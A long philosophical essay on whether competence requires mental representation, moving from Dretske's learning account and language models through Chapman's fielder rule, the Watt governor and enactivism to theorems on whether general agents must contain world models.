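Meaning can be part of a structuring cause. In an ordinary thermostat, the engineer connected the strip to the boiler because the strip's shape indicates the temperature. So what the strip indicates explains why its bending turns on the boiler. This case is of limited interest because the explanation depends on the engineer's thoughts. Dretske looked for a case that doesn't depend on anyone's thoughts, and found one in learning.

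Suppose a rat is in a cage with a light and a lever, and pressing the lever delivers food only when the light is on. The rat has an inner state C that occurs when the light is on. C indicates the light, but at first it has no effect on the rat's paws. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and gets some food. After this has happened several times, C begins to cause the pressing movement, M. If C hadn't indicated the light, pressing the lever when C occurred wouldn't have produced food, and C wouldn't have come to cause M. So C causes M partly because C indicates the light. In Dretske's terms, learning has recruited C because of what it indicates, which gives C the function of indicating the light. C now represents the light, and if an electrode in the rat's brain set C off in the dark, C would misrepresent the light as being on.

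This answers the argument from duplicates without giving Swampman any thoughts. A rat that lightning assembled in a swamp would also press the lever, and the triggering cause would be the same. But the explanation of why C causes M involves the light in the trained rat and only chance in the swamp rat. Content explains why C causes M rather than some other movement, without adding a step to the causal chain.

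According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), many critics thought that Dretske had answered the wrong question. They wanted to know how a belief's content matters each time the belief causes a movement, but he had explained why a given type of belief causes a given type of movement. This is a fair description of what he did, but it isn't clear that anyone who thinks physical causes account for each movement can meet the critics' demand.

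A more serious objection is that representation comes too late to explain the recruitment. While the rat is learning, C only carries information about the light, and that information explains why C is recruited. C comes to represent the light only afterwards. The best reply is that the rat goes on learning. It would eventually stop pressing if the food stopped coming, so C keeps its control over M partly because it continues to perform its function. Content therefore helps explain why an ability lasts, though not how it began.

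Lockery and Stich think Dretske's account fits what neuroscientists know about conditioning and identifies a kind of representation that is useful for studying animals, but is a poor model of human thought. When someone walks to the kitchen because they believe there is beer in the fridge, the belief may be a minute old and may never have guided an action before. Its parts may have a history of successful use, but Dretske would then need to explain how those parts combine into new beliefs that control behaviour through their content.

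### Machines that start with the right states

Dretske's account suggests that nobody could build a machine that thinks from the moment it is switched on. McNamara questioned this in *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) by distinguishing acquiring a new state from having an existing one become a representation. Even if a state can represent something only after the right interaction with the world, the state itself could exist beforehand. Engineers could give a machine states "destined" to acquire particular contents, and those contents would then help govern its behaviour.

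For example, a company might build a robot with a state that occurs near charging points and makes the robot stop there. On Dretske's view, the state initially has only the content its designers gave it. If the robot can learn, and keeps using the state because stopping there works, the state comes to represent charging points in its own right. McNamara thinks this makes Dretske's theory compatible with a modest version of the original hope of AI research. The robot is also a realistic case in which competence comes first, because it finds its charging points on the first day, before any of its states have content of their own.

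Grzankowski applies Dretske's ideas to language models. In an ordinary computer, eight bits of memory may mean "load address 3 into register 6", but only because engineers designed the machine to treat them that way. A language model's training is more like the rat's. Training strengthens whatever inner states help the model predict text, so a state may come to control the output because of what it indicates, even though no engineer chose it. Grzankowski thinks this makes original aboutness possible in a machine, though he leaves open what exactly the states would be about.

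He also thinks researchers can look for such states inside a model. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John gives some milk to someone. The model correctly supplies "Mary". The researchers found a circuit that picks out the names in the sentence, suppresses any name that has occurred twice, and outputs the one that remains. Grzankowski doesn't count this as understanding "give", because nothing in the process depends on who is giving what to whom. He is more hopeful about Othello-GPT, the model that kept a record of the board.

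However, looking inside a model can't by itself show that it meets Dretske's requirement. Suppose that a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained model. The two networks would respond in the same way to every test and every intervention, but on Dretske's theory only the trained one would have representations. To show that a state controls the output *because* of what it indicates, researchers also need to study how it came to do so during training. (A copy of a trained model isn't a Swampman, since its weights came from the original's training.)

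Grzankowski also describes two models that a bank might use to assess mortgage applications, both of which have turned down every Hispanic American applicant. One responds to some strange, financially irrelevant property that, by coincidence, all and only these applicants have. The other represents the applicants' ethnicity and uses it. Grzankowski thinks both are unacceptable but only the second is racist.

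These models aren't duplicates, and they could behave differently. If a new Hispanic American applicant lacked the strange property, the first model might approve the loan and the second wouldn't. So in practice, finding out what a state tracks can help predict what a system will do. Stich could accept this and say that the prediction relies only on which inputs the model responds to, but the moral difference between the models is harder to describe in those terms.

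### Intelligence without content

*Rethinking intelligence*, a conference paper from the University of Luxembourg, rejects both parts of the requirement that Grzankowski takes from Dretske. It argues that intelligence doesn't require states with content, and doesn't require content to cause behaviour.

The case against the first part is that researchers disagree about what mental representation is and whether it is a proper scientific category. If intelligence required mental representation, intelligence would be equally doubtful. Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers have definitions of intelligence that don't mention representation, and the paper suggests using those instead.

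This doesn't show that intelligence is possible without representation. A definition needn't list everything a thing depends on. People could define fire by its heat and flames long before anyone knew it normally needed oxygen. Disagreement about how to analyse representation also doesn't show that representations don't exist. As Shea points out, psychologists and neuroscientists have explained much of behaviour by appealing to representations, although there is no agreed theory of how these get their content.

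The case against the second part is a *reductio*. If intelligence requires that mental contents causally explain behaviour, and they never do, then nothing is intelligent, not even people. People obviously are intelligent, so we should drop the requirement. The argument is valid, but it relies on the claim that contents never causally explain behaviour, for which the paper draws on Egan among others. That claim is plausible for triggering causes, but Grzankowski has a good reply for structuring causes. Explanations that cite them pass James Woodward's test of a causal explanation because they show how things would have been different. If the rat's inner state hadn't indicated the light, it wouldn't have come to move the lever.

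*Rethinking intelligence* proposes to judge systems not by content but by criteria such as how well they succeed, how complex their mechanisms are and how they learn. By these criteria, the paper counts language models as less intelligent than people in important respects, partly because they need far more examples than a child does. But two of these criteria concern a system's inner workings and its history, which Dretske would also examine. A system that succeeds because training has tuned a complex mechanism to its surroundings would do well by these criteria and would also be a good candidate for having states that represent those surroundings. The two views would differ most over a system with a complex mechanism that came about by chance, and over one that succeeds without keeping track of its surroundings internally.

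## Can a system act well without representing its surroundings?

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman described a way for a baseball fielder to reach a high ball just as it comes down, without ever knowing where or when it will land. Predicting the landing point early in the flight would be harder, because the fielder would have to estimate the ball's speed, direction and distance, and then apply something like the laws of motion.

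### The fielder

Suppose first that the fielder is standing exactly where the ball will come down. The ball starts at eye height, flies straight towards the fielder at a constant horizontal speed v, and returns to eye height after T seconds. If we ignore air resistance, its height above eye level after t seconds is

y = ½gt(T − t)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the fielder is

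x = v(T − t)

The fielder looks up at the ball at an angle α whose tangent is the height divided by the distance. The factor T − t cancels, which leaves

tan α = gt/2v

So the tangent grows at the constant rate g/2v. If the ball travels horizontally at 10 metres per second and stays up for four seconds, the tangent is 0.49 after one second, 0.98 after two and 1.47 after three. For a fielder 10 metres too close to the batter, it is 0.74 after one second and 1.96 after two, so its growth is speeding up and the ball will pass overhead. For a fielder 10 metres too far back, the values are 0.37, 0.65 and 0.74, so the growth is slowing down and the ball will drop in front.

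A fielder in the wrong place can therefore keep the growth steady by running back if it speeds up and forward if it slows down. Zaal, Bongers and colleagues (2012) explain in *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* that this brings the fielder to the right place at the right time. The definition of the tangent gives x = y/tan α. When the ball returns to eye height, y is zero. The tangent has been growing steadily and isn't zero, so x must be zero, which means the ball has reached the fielder. This works even with air resistance, which roughly halves the distance a baseball flies.

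A fielder trying to catch a ball only has to track whether the ball's apparent rise is speeding up or slowing down. The fielder doesn't need to know the ball's speed, its distance or the strength of gravity. A ball one metre up and one metre away appears at the same angle as a ball ten metres up and ten metres away, so the fielder can't tell the distance from the angle alone. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* calls this kind of strategy "prospective control", because the fielder responds to the ball's current motion without predicting its future position.

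The fielder may still have states about the world. Something in the fielder's brain presumably varies with the ball's apparent acceleration and affects which way the fielder runs. On a theory like Millikan's, this state could represent the ball as on course to pass overhead, and a gust of wind could make that representation wrong. But we shouldn't assume that the fielder represents Chapman's equation, since a thing can conform to a law without knowing it, as a falling stone does. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* (de Sousa 1991) gives the example of cyclists, who stay upright by steering along a curve proportional to their angle of imbalance divided by the square of their speed, though hardly any of them could use this rule if told it.

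Zaal and colleagues cite studies in which fielders adjusted their speed to keep the ball's apparent acceleration close to zero, as the rule predicts. Fielders also ran differently to the same landing place depending on how high the ball flew, which is hard to explain if they had worked out the place at the start. But the rule can't account for everything fielders do. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) asked six people to catch tennis balls and to call "no" when a ball was out of reach. Someone using only the rule could tell that a ball was out of reach only by running at top speed and still failing to steady its rise. The participants called "no" after 1.4 seconds on average, usually while running below their top speed.

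Other evidence suggests that people do predict where a ball will land. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, had people chase balls in virtual reality with gravity 10% stronger or weaker than normal. They compared Chapman's rule, extended to cover sideways movement, with a model that uses gravity and the size of the ball to predict the landing place. The two give nearly the same paths under normal gravity but different ones when gravity changes, and the runners' paths fitted the predictive model better. In the best fit, Earth's gravity had about a fifth of the weight and the simulated gravity had the rest. This could mean that the brain represents gravity, or only that it is adapted to it.

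Chapman's rule may describe human fielders poorly, but a robot that followed it would still catch balls, which shows that catching a ball doesn't require predicting where it will land.

### Robots without a central model

In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks began building robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had no overall model of their surroundings. Earlier robots typically built a detailed model of a room, used it to plan a route and only then moved, which was slow and often failed when something in the room changed. Brooks's robots had layers of simple behaviours that connected sensors to motors fairly directly. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and another made it head for distant places.

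One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty drinks cans from offices. When its wheels stopped, its arm began to reach, and when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, the hand closed. The arm didn't need to signal to the hand, because the can itself broke the beam. Brooks concluded that the world is its own best model, since it is always up to date and the robot only has to sense it.

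Herbert is a better example of competence than a vending machine because it could cope with offices that people used and rearranged. But its sensors still carried information about walls and cans, and this information guided its movements. A critic can say that Brooks removed the central model but left many small representations in place.

### The Watt governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed, as an even clearer case, the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed steady. The engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder contrasted this with an imaginary computerised governor that measures the speed, compares it with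 the desired speed, calculates a correction, adjusts the valve and starts again.

If the engine turns at speed ω, the angle θ of the arms changes according to

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt)

where n is the gearing between engine and spindle, l is the length of the arms and r measures friction. The first term describes how spinning throws the arms outwards, the second how gravity pulls them down, and the third how friction slows them. The engine's speed depends in turn on θ, because the arms control the valve.

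When the engine runs steadily, the first two terms balance, so

cos θ = g/(l(nω)²)

In a steam engine's governor, a spindle turning 67 times a minute holds 30-centimetre arms at about 48 degrees, and one turning 76 times a minute holds them at about 59 degrees. Van Gelder denied that the angle represents the speed. One of his reasons was that the two match only when the engine runs steadily, since the arms lag behind any change. His main reason was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relation he thought too subtle for the concept of representation.

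Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that the arm angle does represent the speed. The valve can't respond directly to the flywheel's speed, so Watt added the arms to put information about the speed into a form the valve could use. The lag means only that the angle sometimes misrepresents the speed, as any representation must be able to do. Bechtel also sees no reason why one thing can't stand in for another that it influences. *Embodied cognition as analog computation* (2018) supports this last point with the MONIAC, a computer in which flowing water stood for money moving through an economy. The computer's parts also influenced one another continuously.

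Bechtel is right that the valve uses information about the engine's speed. But when the arms lag, they are *wrong* about the speed only because Watt wanted them to register it, so they seem to be about the speed only in a derived sense, as a thermometer is about temperature. In a review of later work on representation, Tonneau suggests that van Gelder and Bechtel disagree because they conceive of representation differently. The example alone can't settle which conception is better. Whether every good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates is a separate, mathematical question.

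### What a representation has to do

We can describe almost anything as representing something. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) describes even the governor in terms of active inference, a framework that treats action as a way of making predictions come true. In *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey (2007) notes that one could describe a rock as believing that it should sit very still. He therefore asks anyone who calls an inner state a representation to explain how it works as one and how its content is relevant to what it does. Ramsey calls this the "job description challenge".

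Ramsey thinks many scientists are wrong to call a state a representation because something reliably causes it. This is like calling part of an organ a pump when that part, however important, only absorbs a chemical. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* reports one of Ramsey's examples, the firing pin of a gun. Pulling the trigger reliably moves the pin, so by this standard the pin would represent the state of the trigger, but it only transmits the trigger's effect to the next part of the gun.

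This rules out detectors such as the frog's fly-detecting cells as representations if they only connect a stimulus to a response. A compass needle is also a detector, but it represents north because a walker uses it to find the way. A theory of inner representations has to explain what counts as use when there is no walker. Ramsey thinks inner maps and models can be used in the required sense, because a mechanism can use their structure to deal with whatever they are maps or models of. If he is right, competence without representation is common in nature, since many animals rely largely on detectors to survive.

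Other philosophers doubt that maps and detectors differ so sharply. Artiga discusses a cricket with cells that respond to the ultrasonic calls of bats. Suppose such a cell fires 50 times faster when "on" than when "off", and a bat's call has 20,000 times the frequency of the background noise. The relation between the cell's two states then corresponds to the relation between the two sounds, and the cricket escapes because of this correspondence. So the cell might count as a very small map. Artiga replies that a traveller uses the distances between dots on a map to learn the distances between cities, whereas the cricket doesn't use the relation between "on" and "off" for anything. But Artiga also doubts that a definition requiring such use picks out a single, scientifically important kind of thing.

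Ramsey's test is whether we would naturally recognise a state's job as representing, and he admits this is partly a judgement call. Ward (2026) proposes a more definite test for states that direct action. Such a state is a representation only if it helps bring about an outcome in a way that isn't tied to any one behaviour. A firing pin can't pass this test, but a state that gets an animal home whether the animal has to walk or swim could.

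### Skilled coping and basic minds

Hubert Dreyfus argued that much of what people do well doesn't depend on representations. A learner driver may change gear at a particular speed because an instructor said so, while an experienced driver simply changes gear when the situation calls for it. Dreyfus called this skilled coping. Drawing on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he thought that a skilled person senses a deviation from a good grip on the situation and moves to reduce it, without having a goal in mind.

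Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015), in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, develop this view with the example of a girl learning to ride a bicycle. Before she can ride, she knows that people ride bicycles. Once she has learned, she experiences the pedals and handlebars as things to push and turn, and she would probably fall if she thought about each adjustment. This describes her experience convincingly. But her brain could represent her posture and speed without her being aware of it, so the description doesn't show how her brain controls the bicycle.

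Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin have an argument that doesn't depend on what skill feels like. Steiner (2019), in *Content, Mental Representation and Intentionality*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Mental representations, as most cognitive scientists conceive of them, are states inside the head that have content by nature.
2. No state inside the head has content by nature.
3. So there are no mental representations of this kind.

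Hutto and Myin use "content" to mean the conditions under which a state would be true, accurate or satisfied. They defend the second premise by arguing that correlation is not content and that nobody has shown how natural selection could turn it into content. They conclude that basic minds, including animal minds and much of human perception and action, have no content. In their view, people acquire thoughts with content by taking part in social practices, especially language.

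One could reply that content may have a natural explanation that nobody has found yet. A supporter of Dretske would say his account of learning already provides one. Piccinini, in *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, adds that if nothing natural can produce content, it is hard to see how language could have it. He also thinks the dispute is partly verbal. If Hutto and Myin won't call the states that Dretske and Millikan describe "representations", scientists can call them "schmepresentations" and continue their work.

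The dispute is more than verbal, however. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, Millikan would say that the frog's internal state misrepresents the pellet. Hutto and Myin can say that the frog fails to get food, but that nothing inside it misrepresents anything.

### Directed at things without representing them

The claim that a system can *act competently* without representing anything is easy to confuse with the claim that a creature can be *directed at* something without representing it. The governor might support the first claim but not the second, because few people think a governor is directed at its engine the way an animal is directed at its prey.

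The tick is a better example for the second claim. It hangs from a branch until it smells butyric acid, found on the skin of mammals. It then drops, runs about in the fur until it feels warm skin, and burrows in. Kiverstein and Rietveld think that such an animal is open to the parts of its surroundings that matter to its way of life, and that this openness is already a kind of intentionality.

Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, explains how an organism can be directed at something without representing it. Directedness belongs to the whole organism or agent, whereas representation is a feature of its mental states and the mechanisms behind them. So a tick could be directed at a mammal even if nothing inside the tick represented one. But Schlicht thinks a creature without representations can be directed only at things that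 exist. Being directed at a fictional character, for example, requires mechanisms that can represent.

Hutto and Myin conclude that simple forms of cognition involve no representation, but Schlicht leaves open whether directedness without representation counts as cognition at all. He also criticises enactivists, who explain the mind through an organism's active engagement with its surroundings, for equating the cognitive with the biological. He wants a theory that leaves room for artificial intelligence.

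If Schlicht is right, understanding could require a creature to be directed at the world without requiring any of its inner states to be about the world. But we still need to know what makes the tick directed at mammals and not just at butyric acid, since it would presumably drop onto anything with the right smell. This is the frog problem applied to the whole animal. If we answer that the tick needs blood, we rely on much the same facts about survival as Millikan does.

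### When the thing isn't there

In all these examples, the thing that matters is present and affects the system. The fielder can see the ball, and the engine turns the governor's spindle. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that other problems are "representation-hungry". Some of these involve things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, such as next year's holiday or what would have happened if the batter had missed. Others involve things that share no simple physical feature. Herbert could detect a can with fairly simple sensors, but no simple sensor could pick out everything in an office that is still under guarantee.

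The fielder's task becomes more like this when the ball disappears. Aguado and López-Moliner hid the ball for the last tenth of its flight and asked people to press a button when they thought it had returned to eye height. When the simulated gravity was stronger than Earth's, people tended to overestimate the remaining time, as they would if they relied on Earth's gravity. They seemed to rely on Earth's gravity more than they had while running with the ball in view.

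Piccinini points to animals that store food in thousands of places and find it again later. He says that representation is the only explanation we have for such abilities, and that robots like Brooks's have not led to an alternative. In reply, the enactivist Hutto suggests that the principles behind Brooks's robots might also explain much of what people do with their hands, and bets that cognitive scientists will need content less and less. To explain planning and abstract thought, enactivists can appeal to language and other public symbols. Kiverstein and Rietveld add that thinking in representations is itself a skill people learn through social practices.

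The appeal to public symbols is plausible for a person planning a holiday with a calendar and a map, but it doesn't help with a bird that buries seeds, because the bird has no language. An enactivist could say that burying the seeds changed the bird so that it tends to search in certain places. But if the change is specific to each place, guides the search and can lead the bird to a place where another animal has taken the seeds, it looks a lot like a representation. Hutto and Myin would have to insist that the bird's search fails without anything inside the bird being inaccurate.

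### Is it understanding?

Kiverstein and Rietveld say that learning to ride changes the girl's "grasp or understanding" of what the bicycle offers her, which an ability-based account of understanding could accept. Chapman's rule doesn't use the value of gravitational acceleration, so a fielder following it could catch balls on the Moon. A program that predicted landing places using Earth's gravity would send the fielder to the wrong spot there.

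But the fielder couldn't use the rule to work out how much farther a ball flies on the Moon, or whether a teammate is better placed to catch it. Someone who could only follow the rule would understand how to catch, in a practical sense, without understanding how balls fly. A good outfielder also thinks about where to throw the ball after the catch and what the runners will do if it drops. These events haven't happened yet and may never happen, and no one has shown a general way to deal with them without something that stands in for them.

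## Do theorems show that a competent agent must contain a model of its world?

Devices like Watt's governor can show only that some tasks don't require a model of the world. Several researchers have tried to prove that other tasks do require one, or that any agent that can handle enough different tasks must have one.

The best-known result of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that regulating a system requires a model of it, and that a brain must therefore form models of its surroundings, but their theorem proves much less.

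### What Conant and Ashby proved

A regulator acts so as to keep some outcome steady while other things vary. In the theorem, an event s in the system and an action r by the regulator together determine an outcome z. The regulator is successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. This is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. It is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied.

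Suppose that a controller has to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees. On cold days it must heat, on mild days it must do nothing, and on hot days it can either open the vents or lower the blinds. A controller that always opens the vents on hot days is no more successful than one that tosses a coin between vents and blinds, but it is simpler, because the weather alone determines what it does. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always works like this. There is a function h such that

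r = h(s)

for every event s. The proof is short. If a regulator sometimes responded to the same weather with two actions that led to different temperatures, it could use one of them more often and the other less, and so make the outcomes less varied. It would then not have been one of the best. So all the actions that a best regulator takes in a given kind of weather must lead to the same outcome, and we can keep one and drop the rest.

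Conant and Ashby call the function h a model. Despite their paper's title, the theorem does not cover every good regulator. They admit that other regulators, which they describe as unnecessarily complex, can do equally well without being models.

It also requires very little of a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that h may assign the same action to every event. If thick walls kept the greenhouse at 20 degrees in any weather, a controller that never did anything would count as a model of the weather. Even when h varies, it only matches actions to situations, as a frog's fly detector does, and can't predict tomorrow's weather. Since entropy measures only variation, a controller that killed the plants by keeping the greenhouse at a constant 60 degrees would count as successful.

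### Copying the disturbance

Control theory has a more rigorous result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Suppose a controller has to cancel a certain kind of disturbance completely, and go on doing so even if the properties of the system change slightly. The controller must then contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. If the disturbance w changes according to dw/dt = Aw, then in the simplest case the controller needs an inner state η that obeys

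dη/dt = Aη + Be

where e is the remaining error and B determines how strongly the error affects η. Once the error reaches zero, η changes by the same law as the disturbance, so the controller can keep cancelling it with no error to guide it.

For example, when a car on cruise control climbs a long, even hill, the slope pulls it back with a constant force, so A is zero and η is a running total of the error. A controller that only opened the throttle in proportion to the current error would need some error to keep the throttle open, so the car would stay slightly below the set speed. With the running total, the car returns to the set speed, and η then corresponds to the steepness of the hill.

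This is a better argument for inner states that track the world, because η varies with the slope and controls the throttle. But η models only the disturbance, not the car or the road, and it would have the same value for a headwind that slowed the car equally. In its classical form, the principle also applies only to linear systems whose laws don't change over time, and versions for other systems need further assumptions, as Ruffini (2025) points out in *The Algorithmic Regulator*.

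Ruffini avoids these restrictions by changing what counts as a model. On this definition, a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator would let us write a shorter complete description of the world. Ruffini assumes that simpler explanations are more probable, and proves that the more a regulator simplifies what the world does, the less likely it is that the regulator and the world share little information. This holds for many kinds of system, but two things can share information without either being about the other, as two copies of the same newspaper do.

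### A model for every doorstop

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that does cover every good regulator. They wanted it to apply even to the many simulated creatures and robots that perform tasks without any apparent model.

In their framework, an agent's state determines its action, and then changes in response to what the agent senses. An observer decides which combinations of agent state x and environment state y count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some non-empty set R of good combinations that the pair never leaves once it is in one of them. When the agent is in state x, the observer can attribute to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states

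ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

Virgo and colleagues prove that these attributed beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. After the agent acts and senses something, the next belief allows for every state the environment could now be in, given the previous belief, the action and what the agent sensed. The agent's actions also make sense given these beliefs and the goal the observer chose.

A doorstop has only one state, so the observer must always attribute the same belief to it, that the door is in a position from which it will stay open. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue and would be worth taking seriously.

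So the theorem covers every good regulator only because it allows trivial models. Virgo and colleagues add that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, and they see their work as developing Dennett's idea that we attribute beliefs to a system to predict it. But attributing beliefs to a doorstop does little to help us predict it. To show that competence requires more than a trivial model, a theorem has to assume a more demanding kind of competence.

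### Agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, make such an assumption. They consider agents that can achieve a wide range of goals, including goals with many steps. They also require more of a model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use the term "world model" loosely, for anything from a predictor to a full simulator. Richens and colleagues use it for a set of estimates of the probabilities

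P(s′ | s, a)

that the environment will move to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. Anyone who had all these probabilities could simulate the environment.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. Its probabilities never change, and the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. An agent may have to achieve several of these in order, and the number of them in the sequence is the overall goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot could either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to consider how likely each course is to succeed.

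An agent, in this framework, is a rule that selects an action given a goal and everything that has happened so far. It doesn't have to be perfect. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability P*, a general agent must achieve it with a probability of at least

(1 − δ)P*

and this must hold for every goal up to some depth n. The number δ limits the agent's regret, or how far it falls short of the best. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

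The theorem is that anyone who knows what such an agent would choose for each goal can work out an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The error limit shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or performs closer to the best possible. Even if an agent fails often, its choices must encode an accurate model if it stays within its regret limit on very deep goals.

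### Reading a probability from choices

Suppose a lever pays off with probability 0.7. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve either by getting at most k payoffs in ten pulls or by getting more than k. Its first action commits it to one of these. Nothing it does afterwards can affect the payoffs, so it should choose whichever is more probable.

The probability of at most 6 payoffs is about 0.35, so when k is 6 a perfect agent chooses "more than 6". The probability of at most 7 is about 0.62, so when k is 7 it chooses "at most 7". An outsider who tries each value of k sees the agent switch at 7, and estimates the probability of a payoff on each pull as 7/10. The estimate is exactly right partly by luck, since the agent would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pulls, a switch at 70 would narrow this range to about 0.694 to 0.704.

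An imperfect agent's choices are less informative. If δ is 0.5, the agent may choose the less probable option as long as it is at least half as probable as the other. It could then choose "at most 6", since 0.35 is more than half of 0.65, or it could still choose "more than 7" when k is 7. But it can't choose wrongly when k is 5 or 8, so it must switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate will be between 0.6 and 0.8. The theorem's formula allows an error of about 0.2 here. (Ten pulls make a goal of depth 21, with one step for the initial commitment and two for each pull.)

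Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions, but the method still worked because they did well on average. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices. But these agents were built to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents built in other ways would have one.

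### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Suppose there are two levers and the agent's only goal is to win on the next pull. If the levers pay off equally often, either choice is optimal, whether they pay off 10% or 90% of the time. Any choices the agent makes are compatible with the levers being equally good, so an outsider can't use them to work out anything about how often either lever pays off, even if the agent is perfect.

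Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Rodney Brooks, who thought that intelligent behaviour in general did not require a model. The theorem counts against that broad claim, but it is about agents that can pursue many purposes. It is therefore consistent with Brooks's can-collecting robot, Watt's governor and Chapman's rule for catching a ball, each of which serves only one.

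Even a perfect agent's choices would not reveal everything. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows that transition probabilities don't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. If the left lever has just lost, knowing that each lever wins 70% of the time doesn't tell us whether the right lever would have won. So a model of transition probabilities can answer some, but not all, of the "what if things had been different" questions that Woodward associates with explanation.

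### Chance and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random and can always see the state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

For agents that choose at random, the theorem requires δ to be less than 0.5. An agent that decided every bet on the lever by tossing a coin would succeed half the time, which is always at least half as good as the best agent could do. But its choices would reveal nothing about the lever.

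Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. We could offer the agent a choice between winning several times in a row and losing once. If the probability of winning is 0.7, the probability of three wins in a row is 0.343, of one loss 0.3, and of four wins in a row 0.24. A perfect agent therefore prefers three wins to one loss, but one loss to four wins. From these two choices alone, we can infer that the probability of winning is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

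The extension to hidden states is odder, as Cifuentes acknowledges, because it applies even to an agent for which every state looks the same. Such an agent can meet the conditions because its goals concern the real states of the environment, whether or not it can tell when it has reached them. There is no time limit, so after making its first choice it can wander at random until it happens to have completed the required number of pulls. It has to choose the more probable option, but it doesn't need to keep track of where it is. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concerned only what the agent observed, the agent could perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world.

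### Recoverable is not the same as represented

Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, meaning the full pattern of what it would do. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. The distinction matters because a pattern of behaviour can carry information that nothing inside the system represents. Someone could work out how often the Moon passes overhead from the sailing times of a ferry in a tidal harbour, though the person who set those times needn't have thought about the Moon.

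An agent could also meet the theorem's conditions by looking up its actions in an enormous table, as Blockhead looks up its replies. An outsider could recover 0.7 from the entries for the different bets. But no entry would stand for that number, and changing one entry wouldn't change the agent's other choices about the lever.

The theorem also applies regardless of where the table came from. Richens and colleagues write that a general agent must have *learned* a model, but their proof depends only on the agent's choices, so it would apply equally to an agent that came together by chance. On teleosemantic theories, that agent's states would not be about anything. The choices also don't settle what the model is a model of. They would be just as correct for bets on a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and it is the person setting the goals who connects them with a lever.

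A critic could add that the theorem builds prediction into its definition of competence. Choosing correctly for every value of k is close to stating the probability, and few everyday tasks require this. Nayebi accepts the general point that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Richens and colleagues have a partial answer, since their proof needs good performance only on a small family of goals, and ordinary choices, such as whether to attempt a repair or fetch an engineer, also depend on which option is more likely to work.

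### Why a changing world requires memory

The best reply to the critic is a case in which the facts change. If the lever always pays off with probability 0.7, the agent's makers could build in the right choices, and none of the agent's states would have to vary with the lever. Suppose instead that the probability is 0.7 on half of all days and 0.3 on the others, and that the agent can find out which kind of day it is only by watching some pulls in the morning. In the afternoon, when nothing in view shows which kind of day it is, the agent has to choose between "at most 5" and "more than 5" payoffs in ten pulls.

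If the agent is in the same inner state on both kinds of day, it must choose the same way on both, so it can't succeed more than about 55% of the time. An agent that can tell the days apart can succeed about 90% of the time. So any agent that does much better than 55% must have an inner state that depends on what it saw in the morning. This applies even to an agent that uses a table, because it needs some record of the morning to find the right entry.

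Nayebi proves a general version of this for average performance, which also covers agents that choose at random. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for agents that must act in several environments without knowing which one they are in. If two environments look the same at some point but require incompatible actions there, a nearly perfect agent's memory must usually differ between the two. Unlike the theorem of Richens and colleagues, these results are about what is inside the agent as well as what it does.

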